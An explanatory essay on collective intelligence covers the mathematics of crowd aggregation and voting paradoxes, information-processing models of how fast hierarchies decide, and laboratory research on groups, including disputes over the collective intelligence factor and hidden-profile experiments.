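Since a variance can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. This holds without any assumption about independence or competence. But the group can still do worse than its best member. If the guesses had been 102, 130 and 140, the group would have been off by 24 and its best member by 2.

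Making a group more diverse doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, although people often read the identity that way, because changing the guesses usually changes both terms on the right. Replacing the guess of 125 with 185 raises the variance from 350 to 1,950, but it also raises the average squared error from 375 to 2,575, and the group is now off by 25 instead of 5. Romaniega (2023) makes this objection in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* and quotes a lecture in which Page mistakenly said that a large collective error requires low diversity. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets it right in a later book, which warns against picking the most diverse team regardless of accuracy. Diversity helps if it comes without a matching loss of individual accuracy, but the identity can't be used to predict when that will happen.

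### What correlated errors cost

We can also calculate how much a large crowd loses when its members make similar mistakes. Suppose *n* people's errors all have variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The sum of the errors has *n* variance terms, each equal to σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms, each equal to *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

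For *m* people with independent errors, the variance of the average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A thousand people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 1,000/200.8, or about 5. Six people with independent errors of the same size would do slightly better. As the group grows, its worth approaches 1/*r*, and for moderate correlations it gets there quickly:

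| Correlation | 10 members | 100 members | 1,000 members | No limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

These figures optimistically assume that people's guesses are right on average. If everyone tends to guess 10% too high, the average will be 10% too high, however many people take part. The formula also applies only to averages. For majority votes, the correlations between pairs of voters aren't enough to determine how accurate the group is.

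The formula helps explain why discussion is hard to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation usually makes members more competent but leaves them sharing more sources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that discussion halves the variance of each person's error and raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.2. In a group of five, the variance of the average falls from 0.24σ² to 0.18σ², so the group should talk before it decides. In a group of a hundred, it rises from about 0.06σ² to 0.10σ² even though every member has become more accurate, so the group should decide without discussion.

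Shared errors can limit how much more intelligent a collective becomes as it adds members. People may make more similar mistakes after seeing each other's guesses, and AI models with similar training may also share errors. A new member whose errors differ from everyone else's can improve the collective more than hundreds who think like the existing members.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Averaging can't produce an idea that nobody had. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page studied groups whose members build on each other's solutions. They concluded that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers can outperform a team of the best individual performers, which they summarized as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they meant differences in how people represent and attack a problem. The University of Michigan's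 *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained at the time that this didn't necessarily mean differences in race, gender or age.

In their model there is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one is best. A problem solver is a fixed procedure that starts from one solution and returns another that is at least as good. Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can make a change. Romaniega gives an example with four solutions and three solvers:

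| Start | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 scores 12/16 and the others score 11/16 each, so solver 1 is the best individual. But starting from a, it stops at b. Ten copies of solver 1 would stop there too, since they all do the same thing. If solver 2 joins, it moves the group from b to c, and solver 1 can then finish by moving to d.

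The theorem has three main assumptions: every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, some solver can move on from any solution that isn't the best, and exactly one solver performs best on average. If solvers are drawn at random from an unlimited supply of copies, then with probability one there are group sizes at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger draw.

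The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. In her illustration, each face of a die stands for one of six different solvers. Fifty throws pick a random group, which will very probably include all six. Keeping the best fifty of 10,000 throws will very probably give fifty copies of the single best solver. The first group always finds the best solution and the second sometimes fails, but this shows only that six different solvers can do more than fifty copies of one of them. Page had suggested applying the theorem when hiring two hundred employees from a pool of thousands, but Thompson replied that the employer would first have to be able to clone the applicants.

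She also showed that the theorem was false as stated. If two solutions have equal value, solvers can swap one for the other forever without getting closer to the best. Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that her criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics. He thought a simple tie-breaking rule would fix the problem. Romaniega answered, I think correctly on the mathematics, that breaking a tie between two inferior solutions doesn't help anyone find the best one.

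Hong and Page had also run a simulation, and Thompson reproduced its result. The solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle, each using its own list of three step lengths. Ten solvers chosen at random from 6,840 outperformed the ten best. But when Thompson made groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. Kuehn accepted that this point has considerable value.

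The simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. If similar solutions have similar values, skill at one part of the problem carries over to others, and groups of the best performers do better than diverse groups. A larger pool of methods can favour diverse groups again. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. This makes the work a weak basis for the uses people have made of it, which include a brief to the US Supreme Court, according to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*.

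Some critics overstate their case. Romaniega claims that in his example no group can outperform solver 1 without including it. This seems to be a mistake, because solvers 2 and 3 together get from a or b to c and average 13/16, while solver 1 averages 12/16. He also proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity, but it assumes that the diverse group has a member who makes one solution worse and that the discussion ends whenever two members undo each other's changes. These assumptions are about as convenient as the ones he criticises. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson concludes more modestly that "choose the best individuals" is not a conceptual truth about building teams.

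Of all the models here, this one comes closest to describing a group that thinks, because the group can reach a solution that no member could reach alone from the same starting point. But it assumes that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better and that no member ever makes a solution worse. A committee that would have voted down AlphaGo's unusual move doesn't meet these conditions.

### The discursive dilemma

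A group that answers each question accurately can still contradict itself. Suppose a city council will repair a bridge only if the bridge is unsafe (p) and the city can afford the work (q). Its three members vote on p, on q and on "p and q":

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

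Each council member's views are consistent, but the council as a whole holds that the bridge is unsafe, that the city can afford to repair it, and that these two claims are not both true.

The council could vote only on p and q and derive the conclusion from the results, or vote directly on the conclusion. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose p and q are both true, and 101 members each have an independent 60% chance of being right about each. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority is right about each premise about 98% of the time, and about both about 96% of the time. But a single member accepts both premises only 36% of the time, so a direct vote on the conclusion will almost always be wrong. The direct vote can be more accurate if members judge the conclusion better than they judge the premises.

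List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can accept every consistent combination of individual judgements, give all members equal influence, decide each proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A group that wants consistent views has to give up one of these conditions. For instance, if the council votes on the premises, it will repair the bridge even though two of its three members think it shouldn't.

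This is a reason to treat a group's view as more than a summary of its members' views, and it is part of List and Pettit's case for group agency. It doesn't follow that the group has a mind, because a clerk with a spreadsheet could apply the rule. But an organisation can notice its contradictions and have a procedure for resolving them, which a crowd can't.

### Arrow's theorem

Groups have a similar difficulty with preferences. Suppose three members rank three plans as follows:

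- Member 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Member 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Member 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. It therefore has no best plan, and whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome. If the group compares A with B first and then the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A and C, it chooses B.

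The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings avoids every such difficulty. With at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule can do all of the following:

- turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete group ranking without cycles;
- rank one option above another whenever every member does;
- rank any two options using only how members rank those two;
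- avoid having a dictator, a member whose strict preferences always become the group's.

The theorem doesn't imply that groups are usually incoherent. Cycles need not arise if members' preferences are similar enough, for example if everyone places the options on the same line from left to right and prefers those nearer to their own favourite. A group can also ask how strongly members feel, which rankings leave out. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging guesses about a fact.

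It does make it harder to treat what a group "wants" as a fact that exists before anyone chooses a decision procedure. In the example above, all three plans have an equal claim to be the group's choice. An organisation can avoid the problem by letting a chief executive decide, and many do so for their most important decisions. The organisation's goals will then be as coherent as hers, but those decisions will be limited by what one person can understand and has time to consider.

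## Why large organisations decide slowly

If a chief executive takes every important decision herself, each one has to wait until she has read about it. Herbert Simon, a social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, built much of his work on this limit. He called people's rationality "bounded", because finding out about alternatives takes time and effort and nobody can know all the consequences of a choice. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* explains that people therefore "satisfice", meaning they do as well as they think is possible, which may fall short of the best.

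Simon added in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Sending the executive more reports doesn't help if she already reads all day. An organisation can hold far more information than any of its members, but when a decision depends on all of it, someone has to bring it together, and that takes time.

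### Prices that nobody has to collect

Friedrich Hayek thought that nobody needs to bring together all the knowledge in an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning, pointing out that a lot of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, surplus stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Statistics leave this out because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. A central board that gathered all the facts before issuing orders could not use such knowledge promptly.

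In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on it or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Like the carmaker in Farrell's example, these users need to know only the price and their own business.

Hayek's explanation of how a market can respond without anyone understanding the whole situation is a good one, but he gave no measurements of how quickly this happens. People mostly rely on reports and meetings for decisions that a price can't settle, such as whether a council should close a school.

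### Hierarchies as parallel processors

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner worked out how fast a hierarchy can handle reports. He treated managers as processors with limited capacity. He judged a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and acting on the decision.

Suppose a company wants to pick the best of 1,000 possible projects and has a report on each. Reading a report and comparing it with the best so far takes an hour, so one person would need 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The company could instead have 100 people read ten reports each and pass their favourite to one of ten managers. Each manager compares ten favourites and passes one to the head, who compares the last ten. Each of the three layers takes ten hours, so the company decides in 30 hours, about 33 times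 as fast as one person. The 111 people do 1,110 hours of work in total, 11% more than one person would.

Radner found a faster design. In the three-layer tree, the managers and the head sit idle while the others read. In Radner's tree everyone starts by reading reports, including the head. With 100 people, that again takes ten hours. They then pair up, and one member of each pair spends an hour comparing the two favourites, which halves the number left. After seven rounds only one remains, so the decision takes 17 hours. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the delay for *N* reports and *P* people, when the numbers divide evenly, as

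*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*

As a company adds people, each person has less to read, but the group needs more rounds of comparison. For 1,000 reports, the delay never falls below 11 hours, whether the company uses 500 people or 1,000.

| Structure | People | Hours to decide | Hours until the next batch can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A head and 100 readers | 101 | 110 | 100 |
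| Three layers, ten items each | 111 | 30 | 10 |
| Radner's tree | 100 | 17 | 17 |

The last column, which assumes that people keep the same roles, gives one reason why most hierarchies don't look like Radner's. In the three-layer tree, the readers can start a new batch as soon as they have passed on their favourites, so the company can make a decision every ten hours. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) reports that Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont derived a more conventional hierarchy by assuming that new data keep arriving. A hierarchy that suits a steady stream of routine decisions (high throughput) will probably be slower than necessary on a single urgent one (high latency).

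In this model, size alone does not make an organisation very slow. With enough staff, even a million reports would take only 21 hours. Real organisations often take months over much less, so most of their delay must come from things the model leaves out.

### What summaries lose

Radner's results apply to operations such as adding numbers or finding the largest, where people can combine partial results in any order and lose nothing. Most reports lose detail when people combine them. Suppose the 1,000 reports are one-page customer complaints, and every reader and manager condenses ten pages into one. The head then reads ten pages of summaries instead of the original 1,000 pages. If each of the two people between a complaint and the head has an 80% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail reaches her 64% of the time.

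Facts that matter only in combination are more likely to be lost. Suppose each of the 100 readers gets ten complaints, exactly one of which mentions failing brakes. Each reader sees a single case and reasonably leaves it out, so the head never learns of a fault that a hundred customers have reported. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post that compares corporations to "unfriendly" AI, claims that corporations are poor at passing information up a hierarchy and even worse at adding up small correlations in what their members think. The post offers no evidence, but the brakes example shows how this could happen even if everyone is honest and competent.

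Lost detail also causes delay. If the head asks a question whose answer isn't in her ten pages, the question has to go down to the readers, and their answers have to come back up through the same layers. That could easily take another 30 hours, and a difficult decision may need several rounds.

### Old data

While reports move up the hierarchy, the facts in them go out of date. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied a firm that has to keep estimating a total, such as the demand from all its sales offices. A large firm can do worse than several small ones, even if it makes each division work like a small firm. Each division would have only its own forecast, but the large firm needs the total, and by the time someone has added up the forecasts, they are older than those a small firm would use.

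Van Zandt and Radner also found that size has advantages. Independent ups and downs partly cancel, and information about one market can help to predict another. A large firm can also use fresh data for some of its markets and older data for the rest. Whether delay outweighs these benefits depends on how the markets behave and how quickly they change. In the model in Van Zandt's later paper, *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, the best hierarchies become smaller as the environment changes faster. Letting lower offices take some decisions allows a hierarchy to grow larger, but beyond some size the top office still costs more than its information processing is worth.

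An organisation is slow only relative to how quickly its situation changes. Taking 30 hours to decide is fast when choosing a factory site but too slow to be useful when answering a cyberattack. If AI speeds up a firm and all its competitors, the firm's data could also go out of date faster, so the firm may be no better off.

### Brooks's law

In Radner's model, people only need to pass on results, but in practice they often also need to agree on how their parts will fit together. Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this was an oversimplification, but argued that experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, that some tasks can't be split, and that a larger team has more coordinating to do.

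A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and has to spend half an hour of that time talking to each colleague. A team of 20 then has 610 hours a week left for other work, and a team of 40 has 820. A team of 60 has only 630, and a team of 81 has none, because each person spends all 40 hours talking to colleagues.

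Few large organisations work like this, because they don't let everyone coordinate with everyone. The 111 people in the three-layer tree form 6,105 pairs but have only 110 reporting lines. Managers can also reduce the need to talk by dividing the work well. Garicano and Prat describe a result of Jacques Crémer's that a firm should group its units so that dealings between divisions are as predictable as possible. Layers of management are thus partly a remedy for Brooks's problem, but at the price of the lost detail and stale data described above. (Groups of AI agents have coordination costs too, though the amounts may be very different.)

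### An executive who can talk to everyone

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind suggest that AI could avoid this trade-off. They argue that human organisations need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers.

In the example of the 1,000 reports, removing the ten managers and having the 100 readers report directly to a human head raises the delay from 30 hours to 110, because she now has 100 favourites to compare. Direct contact with every reader doesn't help her if she can't take in what they say quickly enough. If an AI head works *s* times as fast as a person, the delay is 10 + 100/*s* hours. This equals the three-layer tree's delay when *s* is 5 and becomes shorter than that of Radner's tree when *s* is about 15.

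An AI that reads *s* times as fast as a person needs 1,000/*s* hours to read all 1,000 reports itself. Once *s* is above 90, this is quicker than waiting for people to read them first. At a thousand times human speed, the AI would need one hour alone and just over ten with the readers' help. Working alone, it would also see all hundred complaints about the brakes. So DeepMind's suggestion holds in this model if the AI is fast enough. But the improvement comes mainly from what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, and the people in the organisation contribute less and less to the analysis.

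Fewer layers can also make decisions worse. Schulte and Grüner assumed that managers sometimes discard the better of two options, and found that adding layers to the steeper hierarchies makes decisions better as well as faster. If each comparison has a 10% chance of going wrong, their formulas imply that the three-layer tree picks the best of 1,000 projects about 21% of the time, and the flat structure about 5%. One person who reads all the reports in turn does so only about 1% of the time, because a good project read early has to win hundreds of comparisons.

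An AI head could avoid most of this by comparing the projects in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The best project would then face only ten comparisons and win about 35% of the time. So the result reflects the order of comparisons more than the value of managers. The test is also harsh, because the second-best project might be nearly as good, and real readers make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. More seriously, an AI with a blind spot could make the same mistake in every round, whereas the model assumes that mistakes are independent.

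Van Zandt and Radner's model also leaves out where reports come from. Someone has to notice that a machine is idle and think it worth reporting. An AI that could question every employee might learn more of this than a form does, but employees could also hide things from it. Van Zandt and Radner set aside people's motives for doing so.

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler similarly conjectured that information technology would make middle management fade away and move decisions to the top. *Organization Structure* (Marschak, 2006) contrasts this with the more recent, opposite idea that firms will give unit managers wider authority. The early evidence that Van Zandt and Radner review fits the more recent idea better, since information technology was correlated with smaller firms and with more decentralised decisions inside firms. But correlations are limited evidence, and that technology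 sent and stored reports without understanding them. An AI that can read a report and ask a sensible question about it could affect firms differently, so the older evidence is only a weak reason to doubt DeepMind's suggestion.

### What faster analysis cannot save

Even an executive who reads instantly may have to wait before acting. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that when engineers speed up one part of a computation, the rest limits the total gain. The same arithmetic applies to institutions. Suppose a planning decision takes 100 days, of which analysis takes 60 and notice, consultation and voting take 40. If AI makes the analysis *s* times as fast, the decision takes

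40 + 60/*s* days

If an institution takes 100 days to reach a decision and 60 of them go to analysis, making the analysis ten times as fast cuts the total to 46 days. Even instant analysis would leave 40 days, so the process would be at most two and a half times as fast. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires a factor of about ten, which this institution could not reach with any AI unless it also changed its procedures.

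The other 40 days also become more noticeable, because they made up 40% of the original delay but make up 87% of the remaining 46 days. Halving them would save 20 days, while further progress in AI could save at most six. Officials who want faster decisions will have a strong reason to cut notice and consultation, even if these were never the problem.

### Delay as waste and delay as a safeguard

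Some of this delay protects people and some achieves nothing. A reasonable test is whether removing a delay would make decisions worse or harder to challenge.

A file waiting in an inbox usually fails this test. Suppose cases reach an official at random, and each takes her an hour on average. In the simplest queueing model, if 0.9 cases arrive per hour, the average case takes ten hours to complete, including nine hours of waiting. If AI makes her twice as fast, the average falls to under an hour. Speeding up the work can therefore save much more than the working time. The planning example leaves this out because it treats 60 days as a fixed amount of analysis. If AI instead makes applications easier to write, so that 0.99 arrive per hour, and the official works no faster, the average rises to 100 hours.

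A second opinion takes time, but it changes which projects are approved. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which fallible people screen projects. Suppose each official approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If two officials must both approve, 64% of good projects pass and 9% of bad ones. If either can approve a project alone, 96% of good projects pass and 51% of bad ones.

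A second chamber of parliament works roughly like the rule that both must approve. It blocks more bad laws but also more good ones, and the delay is worthwhile if a bad law does lasting harm. An appeal against a refusal works more like the rule that one approval is enough, because the applicant gets another chance. Appeals make sense where wrongly refusing someone, such as a disabled person claiming a benefit, is worse than wrongly paying. Sah and Stiglitz's model doesn't show how much checking is best in either case, since that depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

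The benefit of a second official also depends on how independently she judges. If she reads only the first official's memo and always agrees, the approval rates stay at 80% and 30%, and her time is wasted. A second review could add almost as little if both officials rely on the same AI summary.

Two officials can review a project at the same time even if both have to approve it. Reviewing in sequence takes longer but saves labour, because the second official doesn't have to review projects that the first has rejected. If AI greatly reduces the labour each review takes, an institution could run its reviews in parallel and decide sooner without giving up any of them.

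Notice periods are harder to shorten. They give people time to learn that a decision affects them and to tell officials things they don't know, such as that the route of a proposed road floods every spring. AI could help a resident understand a 400-page plan in an evening, but it can't ensure that she hears about the plan while she is in hospital. Where a decision is easy to reverse, officials can act at once and hear objections afterwards. Later objections are a poor substitute for notice when someone has already lost their home. Governments have done serious harm by automating decisions about benefits without giving people an effective way to object.

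## Laboratory experiments on human groups

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals in controlled experiments for about a century. They examine what a small group gains by working together and whether a group that does well on one task also does well on others.

### Groups against individuals

In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave 21 people and five groups of four a set of puzzles, such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. On three of the puzzles, the individuals succeeded in 5 of 63 attempts and the groups in 8 of 15. Nobody solved the experiment's last two problems. But AI Impacts reports that most of the suggestions groups rejected on those problems were wrong, and that the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had proposed it.

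Error-checking is only part of a group's advantage, because a group of four also has four chances to include someone who could have solved the puzzle alone. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon made this point in 1955. If each person has an 8% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of four will succeed 1 − 0.92⁴ = 28% of the time. Shaw's groups solved 53%, but five groups are too few to tell how much of the difference came from discussion.

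Donald Taylor and William Faust (1952) had students play "twenty questions" alone, in pairs or in groups of four. Both kinds of group needed fewer questions and less time than individuals, but used more person-minutes. Groups of four failed less often than pairs, but were otherwise no better.

Other early results also depended on the task. Robert Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. Kate Gordon's 1924 result, that larger groups judge weights more accurately, came from averaging individual estimates, so it is evidence about averaging, not teamwork.

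The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group's members could achieve and what the group does achieve. Brainstorming is a simple way to measure it. In 1958 Taylor and two colleagues compared groups of four with the pooled lists of four people who had worked alone, counting repeated ideas once. The pooled lists had nearly twice as many ideas. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the loss to waiting, since only one person in a group can talk at a time. People who worked separately but had to wait for others to finish speaking lost a similar share of their ideas. This loss should mostly disappear if everyone writes at once.

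### The collective intelligence factor

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists call the ability that the tests seem to measure in common *g*, or general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups and called the result *c*.

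In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, judged a moral dilemma, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

To extract a factor, researchers rescale the scores so that every task has the same variance, and look for the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. If there are *k* tasks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share it captures is

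(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The average correlation between the five tasks was 0.28, for which the formula gives a share of 42%. The actual share was 43%, within the 30–50% range typical of individual intelligence tests.

That range is easy to reach, since five unrelated tasks would give 20% and an average correlation of 0.125 between tasks is enough for 30%. The comparison with chance is better evidence. By the test Woolley and colleagues used, a factor had to capture about 28% of the variance to count as more than noise. The first factor exceeded that threshold, and the next one captured only 18%. A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, gave very similar figures.

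The *c* factor also predicted how well groups did on a new task, checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in 40 groups. In the second study, groups designed a building under strict rules, and *c* again predicted their scores better than members' intelligence did. Intelligence did predict the scores of 63 people who did the design task alone.

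Woolley and colleagues then looked for what distinguished groups with a high *c*. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it, and three other things did:

- **Social sensitivity**, measured by how well members could judge emotions from photographs of people's eyes, had a correlation of 0.26 with *c*.
- **Unequal turn-taking** had a correlation of −0.41, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored worse. Only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded this.
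- **The proportion of women** had a correlation of 0.23, apparently in large part because women scored higher on social sensitivity.

In an analysis that included all three, only social sensitivity remained statistically significant, and only just. The results are also correlations, so they don't show that making people take turns would make a group cleverer. A group may talk more evenly because all its members have something useful to say.

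### Critics and replications

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from this research and concluded that the data did not support a general factor with much influence across a wide range of group tasks. Credé said in the World Economic Forum article *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) that team performance depends on several things, such as leadership, communication and decision-making skills. Some of Woolley's original team defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018).

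One statistical objection to *c* is that it explains only about 30% of the variance in a typical task, while a common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 50%. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) give a good reply in *g versus c*: the figure was also 30% for an ordinary individual IQ test in one of the studies they reviewed. Anyone who rejects *c* on this ground would also have to reject a lot of the evidence for *g*.

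Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accepted that groups differ in general ability but attributed about 80% of the differences in group IQ to the IQ of the members. Across three studies with 106 groups, they found a strong first factor in the groups' scores, but no effect of turn-taking, social sensitivity or the number of women.

Studies of groups that communicate by text gave conflicting results. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, by a team that included Woolley, found a first factor in both online and face-to-face groups, and the eyes test predicted it equally well in both. Barlow's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* summarises an experiment with 86 online groups that found no consistent factor. The first factor there captured 42% of the variance, close to Woolley's 43%, but with only three tasks, it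 would have captured at least a third whatever the data. Only half of the correlations were positive.

Rowe and colleagues collected the replication attempts up to 2019. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators found the factor, and every independent attempt failed at least in part. The independent teams often used other tasks, so this difference doesn't have to mean bias, but it is a bad sign for a supposedly general factor. About 80% of the studies were also too small to reliably detect the relationships they tested.

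Rowe and colleagues pooled the studies and found that performance on a separate task had a correlation of 0.26 with *c* and 0.06 with members' average IQ. These figures favor *c*, but all except one of the samples behind the 0.26 came from Woolley and her collaborators. Earlier meta-analyses of a much broader literature had put the correlation between members' average IQ and group performance at 0.28. By that figure, giving the members an ordinary IQ test predicts group performance about as well as testing the group for *c*.

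The largest study in favour of the factor, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the first factor captured 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) objects that all 22 studies were the team's own, that only about half had been published, and that studies with other tests were left out. So the result is strong evidence that one set of tests gives consistent results, but weaker evidence that the factor would appear with any broad set of tasks.

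Rowe, Hattie and Munro also tested 29 groups of students. They concluded that two factors, roughly corresponding to reasoning and acquired knowledge, fit the results better than one. Their sample can't really settle this. Adding the second factor improved the chi-square measure of fit by 3.3, less than the 3.84 usually required for one extra parameter, and even the two-factor model fit poorly.

In the same 2024 experiment, groups' scores on matrix puzzles, a standard type of IQ question, had a correlation of 0.69 with their members' average IQ. The correlation in Woolley's first study was only 0.19, even though individuals and groups took similar tests there too. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, and nobody seems to have explained it. Perhaps the groups in the earlier study made poor use of their best members. The choice of task also matters, because members' IQ in the 2024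 experiment had a correlation of only 0.24 with the group's total score.

In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs of Australian students on problems with one correct answer. They found a single factor in the pairs' performance, which correlated 0.65 with the members' own intelligence. Social sensitivity still helped a little after they accounted for intelligence and confidence, but equal turn-taking didn't. In the third of pairs that gained most from working together, the talking tended to be less evenly shared than in the low-scoring pairs. When two people work on a question with a right answer, it may be sensible to let the better-informed person lead.

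The pairs scored 80% on the matrix puzzles, while their members had averaged 69% alone. The better of two people is normally about 0.56 standard deviations above the average, so given the spread of the scores, the better partner probably got about 80% alone too. These pairs may therefore have gained little beyond working out whose answer to trust.

*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), by members of the original research programme, reanalyses a dataset of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. A hierarchical model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning explained the data best, particularly in established groups. Both sides now describe a group's ability as having distinct parts, which brings them closer than they were in 2017, but they still disagree about how much of that ability comes from the members' own intelligence.

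### What a general factor would prove

If further replications confirm *c*, we would know that some groups are better than others across a range of tasks, and that an hour or two of testing helps predict which. That would be useful to employers and would count against the older view that a group's ability is specific to each situation.

A collective intelligence factor, *c*, describes differences between groups, so it would not show that groups are more intelligent than individuals. Subtracting 20 points from every group's score would leave the factor unchanged, and researchers could still find it if every group did worse than its best member on every task. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* uses a different definition, chosen to fit research on animal swarms and the wisdom of the crowd, and counts a group as collectively intelligent only if interaction makes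 it perform better than individuals.

A single factor can also appear without a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that this can happen when each test draws on many small, unrelated abilities and the tests share some of them. Groups that do well at brainstorming might also do well at planning because both tasks need fluent English and someone to keep track of time.

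"General" also means something much narrower here than in "artificial general intelligence". Each test battery contains three to about ten tasks that the experimenters chose, and each task takes minutes. The groups don't have to notice a problem, decide whether it matters or keep working on it for a year.

### Hidden profiles

A group should have the largest advantage over its members when each of them knows something the others don't. Suppose three managers are choosing between two suppliers. All three know the same three points in favour of supplier B. There are six points in favour of supplier A, but they are split among the managers, so each knows only two. Each manager sees three points for B and two for A, so all three would vote for B. If they pooled what they knew, they would see six points for A and choose it.

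Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Voting can't solve it, however many people take part, so it is a good test of whether discussion gives a group something that aggregation doesn't.

Groups mostly fail to combine information that is split among their members. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the same information was divided so that each member saw only some of his strengths, an arrangement called a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. In 2012 Li Lu and two colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. The groups spent far more of their discussion on information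 everyone already had than on information only some members had.

Probability explains part of this. If each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. People also tend to arrive with a preference based on what they know, and then argue for it.

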